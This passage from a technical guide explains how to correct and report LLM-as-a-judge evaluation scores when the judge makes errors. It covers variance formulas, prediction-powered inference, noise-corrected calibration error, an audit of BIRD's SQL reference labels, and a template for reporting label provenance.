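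The uncertainty comes from three estimates: the judge's acceptance rate, f and s. With n answers labelled only by the judge, and m_r right and m_w wrong answers in the audit, the approximate variance of the corrected score is:

[ observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − A)² × f(1 − f) / m_w + A² × s(1 − s) / m_r ] / (s − f)²

| Source of uncertainty | Term in the numerator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, from 1,000 answers | 0.00024 | 26% |
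| f, from 50 wrong answers | 0.00004 | 5% |
| s, from 150 right answers | 0.00062 | 69% |

Dividing the total by 0.76² gives a standard error of 3.9 points and a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 84%. The paper's recommended small-sample adjustment moves either end by less than half a point. The interval around the uncorrected score would be much narrower, from 59% to 65%, but the corrected estimate is more than ten points above it.

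Most of the width comes from s, because the auditors saw only 150 right answers. Having the judge label 100,000 answers instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin only from 7.7 points to 6.7. Auditing 800 answers instead of 200 would reduce it to about 5.2.

One alternative is to ignore the judge and use only the audit. The auditors found 150 of 200 answers right, an accuracy of 75% with an interval of 69% to 81%. This interval is narrower than the corrected one, so in this example using the judge's thousand labels made the estimate less precise.

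*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the correction does better than the audit alone. For a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, this requires labeling at least about 85% of each correctly, even with unlimited answers to judge. At 90%, the correction does better only for models whose true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, which also compares responses. It therefore makes sense to do this calculation after a small pilot audit, before paying for a large run of judge labels.

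### An audit of database queries

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula to estimate how many reference answers are wrong in BIRD, a benchmark that pairs questions in English with reference queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The study sampled 200 of BIRD's 1,534 development tasks at random. Two PhD students reviewed each task independently, and two professors settled the disagreements. The reference query was wrong in 68 tasks, or 34%.

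SALUS is also the name of their automatic checker. Four language models each write their own query, and the checker combines the results with other signals, such as whether the reference query counts something when the question asks "how many". Here, s in the formula is the share of wrong references that the checker flags (62 of 68 in the sample, or 0.91), and f is the share of sound ones that it flags (15 of 132, or 0.11). The checker flagged 42.8% of the full set, which gives a corrected error rate of about 39%, with an interval of 33% to 45%.

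The audit alone gives an interval of 27% to 41%, so adding the automatic flags narrowed it only slightly. The flags raised the estimate by five points because the checker flagged a larger share of the full set (42.8%) than of the sample (38.5%). The sample probably contained a somewhat smaller share of bad references than the full set.

BIRD's maintainers released an updated version in November 2025 after a review by PhD students and engineers, but 47 of the 68 errors were still there. Zhou and colleagues remeasured the checker's error rates on the updated version and estimated that 37% of that version's references were wrong. For Spider, an older benchmark, they estimated 27%. Other audits of BIRD have reported error rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because auditors define an error differently. *SALUS*, for example, counts some ambiguous questions as errors because the reference query follows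 only one reading.

They conclude that label errors could account for any gap of less than 5.1 points between two systems, and that BIRD's leading system can't be reliably distinguished from the next 20. This calculation is cautious because it assumes that each bad reference could change the gap by the largest possible amount, so some smaller gaps are probably real.

### Error rates borrowed from another model

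Auditing every model is expensive, so evaluators may want to measure s and f once and reuse them for several models. This works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them.

Suppose model A is right on 70% of questions and model B on 75%. The judge accepts 4% of wrong answers from either model, but it accepts 80% of A's right answers and only 70% of B's, which are longer. The measured scores are 57.2% for A and 53.5% for B. If the evaluator corrects both scores with the rates from A's audit, they become 70% for A and 65% for B. The correction increases A's lead, even though B is more accurate.

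Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. With one judge, Mistral Large, s − f on the biology questions was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. Using one set of error rates for both models on these questions gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

The correction divides by s − f, so a small value greatly magnifies any mismatch in the rates. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model, with an interval. If the interval for the difference in s − f between two models excludes zero, the same error rates shouldn't be used for both. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that shared rates are safe, because a small audit can easily miss a real difference.

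### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced another way to combine a few trusted labels with many cheap ones. The method takes the accuracy that the auditors measured and uses the judge only to adjust for an unusually easy or hard audit sample:

A = audited accuracy + λ × (acceptance rate on the other answers − acceptance rate on the audited answers)

In the original method, λ is 1. The judge in the example accepted 62% of the 1,000 answers and 61% (122) of the 200 audited ones. The audit sample therefore looks slightly harder than average, and the estimate rises from 75% to 76%.

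*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) made λ adjustable, so that a weak judge gets less weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance-minimising λ, which is about 0.5 in this example. When the audit supplies both error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction fits the same formula with λ = 1 / (s − f), which is 1.32 here.

| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% interval |
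|---|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 0 | 75% | 69–81% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.5 | 75.5% | 71–80% |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | 76% | 70–82% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.32 | 76% | 69–84% |

The tuned method is the most precise. Auditing alone would take about 320 answers to match its precision, so the judge's 1,000 labels saved the auditors from checking about 120 answers. The original method is no more precise than the audit alone because it gives this judge's labels too much weight. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the judge is imperfect.

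With this method, a bad judge fails to improve precision but doesn't make the interval invalid, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. However, the judge must be independent of the audit. If someone rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 200 audited answers, those answers will understate its errors on the rest. Evaluators should therefore use one part of the audit to improve the prompt and another to estimate the score. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many trusted labels a study needs.

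Prediction-powered inference is a poor choice if the audited answers differ in accuracy from the answers they are meant to represent. Suppose an evaluator reuses the old audit for a new model that answers only 50% of questions correctly, and the judge's s and f are unchanged. The judge accepts 42% of the new answers. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.42 − 0.04) / 0.76, or 50%, which is correct. The original prediction-powered method gives 56%, and the tuned one gives about 65%, because both rely on the old model's 75% accuracy.

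*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found a similar trade-off with a different method. That method was considerably more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the audit and test sets had the same accuracy. But its error reached 14 points when their accuracies differed, while the correction's average error stayed below one point.

The choice therefore depends on where the audit came from. The tuned method suits a random sample of the same model's answers. If the audit comes from elsewhere, only the Rogan-Gladen correction might work, and it requires the judge to have the same error rates on the audited answers as on the answers being scored.

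### Correcting expected calibration error

Hanada and Futami apply the Rogan-Gladen idea to calibration by replacing each label with a corrected one. If L is 1 when the labeller marks an answer right and 0 when it marks it wrong, the corrected label is:

U = (L − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.80 and f = 0.04, "right" becomes 1.26 and "wrong" becomes −0.05. These numbers look strange for a single answer, but their averages are correct. Among answers that are in fact right, the labeller accepts 80%, so the average is 0.8 × 1.263 − 0.2 × 0.053, or 1. Among wrong answers, the same calculation gives 0. The average of U in any group of answers is therefore an unbiased estimate of the group's true accuracy. The noise-corrected ECE uses it in place of the measured accuracy:

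NC-ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × | mean U in b − mean confidence in b |

The strict judge in the previous section had these error rates. For the group with 70% confidence, the correction turns the measured accuracy of 57.2% into (0.572 − 0.04) / 0.76, or 70%. It also restores the true accuracies of the other two groups, so the perfectly calibrated model's ECE falls from 0.13 to zero.

If several people label each answer, the method averages their corrected labels, giving the least noisy annotators the most weight. It can also estimate s and f without an audit by using the methods of Dawid and Skene or Hui and Walter, but it then relies on their independence assumption as well. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) uses a related approach to adjust the confidence of medical image classifiers when some labels are wrong.

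**When error rates depend on confidence.** The correction assumes that the labeller's error rates for right and wrong answers are each the same at every confidence level. One judge in the previous section violates this assumption when it labels a perfectly calibrated model's answers. It accepts 95% of right answers in the 95% confidence group but only 60% in the 50% confidence group. It accepts 4% of wrong answers in both groups.

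If the groups are equally large, an audit that pools them would give s = 0.83. The table shows the effect of using that value for both groups.

| Confidence and true accuracy | Accuracy from the judge's labels | "Corrected" accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 110% |
| 50% | 32% | 35% |

The ECE should be zero, but it is 0.11 with the raw labels, and the correction raises it to 0.15. An accuracy above 100% is a warning sign, but milder violations won't push accuracy that high. A better check is to calculate s separately for the more and less confident halves of the audit sample. With 75 right answers in each half, a difference as large as 95% versus 60% would be obvious, but a five-point difference would not.

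Hanada and Futami's error bound has three terms. Narrower groups reduce the grouping term but increase the sampling term, because each group contains fewer answers. A small s − f also increases the sampling term, because corrected labels vary more, and it magnifies any errors in the estimates of s and f.

The best number of groups grows with the cube root of the number of answers, and the combined error from grouping and sampling shrinks at the same rate. Halving that error therefore takes about eight times as many answers. The bound includes the unknown true error rates, so an evaluator can't use it alone to calculate a confidence interval.

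In simulations with three annotators, estimating the error rates from the annotators' labels worked nearly as well as knowing the true rates. With 8,000 examples, the method's ECE estimates were off by an average of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points when it used every example both to estimate the rates and to measure calibration. Splitting the examples between the two tasks gave larger errors. In one of the simulations, a simple majority vote did about as well as the method.

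Corrected labels also helped when Hanada and Futami used them to adjust the confidence of classifiers trained on tabular data. On the mortgage dataset HMDA, where fitting to the annotators' average labels had raised ECE, the best corrected method lowered it from 6.4 points to 0.8. Calibration improved in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and method. However, the simulated annotators had fixed error rates, so they satisfied the method's main assumption by design.

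A harder test used the animal and vehicle photographs, where whether an adjustment appeared to improve calibration depended on the choice of labels. Fitting the classifier's confidence to the average human vote lowered ECE against the votes from 2.8 points to 0.5 but worsened calibration against the original labels. Fitting to the corrected labels raised ECE against the votes to 4.3 points but lowered it against the original labels. By the noise-corrected ECE, which is calculated only from human votes, fitting to the corrected labels helped and fitting to the average vote did not, the same result as with the original labels.

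This is encouraging, because real annotators' mistakes probably depend on the photograph, which might have violated the assumption. But this is only one dataset with two labels, and photographs of animals and vehicles are easier to label than long answers from a language model.

An evaluator could avoid the assumption about confidence by using prediction-powered inference separately in each confidence group, but the auditors would then need to label enough answers in every group. With 200 audited answers and ten groups, each group would have about 20, and the margin of error on its accuracy would be roughly 15 points. The noise-corrected ECE needs fewer audited answers because it uses the same s and f for every group. A reasonable compromise is to use three or four wide groups and report both calculations. If they differ by more than sampling error can explain, the judge's error rates probably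 depend on confidence.

### A reporting template

Readers can check these corrections only if the evaluator publishes where the labels came from. Each label needs a source, supporting evidence, the date it was last checked, and a status of verified or inferred. The reference answer and the judgement of the reply need separate entries. The table shows invented entries for the question about how many stars per hour Annie Jump Cannon could classify.

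| Field | Reference answer | Judgement of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 200 | wrong |
| Source | an annotator reading an encyclopedia | an LLM judge, with its version and prompt |
| Evidence | web address and quoted passage | question, reference answer and reply |
| Date | 3 March 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Status | inferred | inferred |

An answer should count as verified in the final score only if both entries are verified.

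With the scores, the evaluator should report the size of the audit, how the evaluator drew the sample, and s and f for each model with intervals. Scores on verified and inferred labels should appear separately, as in this invented evaluation:

| Labels | Answers | Marked right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 700 | 560 | 80% |
| Inferred | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 830 | 83% |

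The ten-point difference may arise because the questions with inferred labels are easier, so it doesn't show that those labels are too generous. An audit can show how much the inferred labels could matter. If auditors checked 100 other labels from the same source and found eight wrong, the upper end of the 95% interval for the error rate would be about 15%, which allows for up to 45 wrong labels among the 300.

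If all 45 are wrong answers marked right, the true number of right answers is 785, and the accuracy is 78.5%. Right answers marked wrong can't change the score as much, because the labeller marked only 30 of the inferred answers wrong. If all 30 were right, the accuracy would be 86%. The evaluator would report 83%, with bounds of 78.5% and 86%.

These bounds are wider than the range around a corrected estimate would usually be, but they require no assumption about which answers the labeller gets wrong. They account only for label errors in these 1,000 answers. Allowing for a different draw of questions as well would widen the range to about 76% to 88%.

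The same bounds apply to calibration. If the model's average confidence is 84%, it could be overconfident by up to 5.5 points or underconfident by up to 2. To find out which, an evaluator should audit more of the 300 inferred labels before adjusting the model's confidence.
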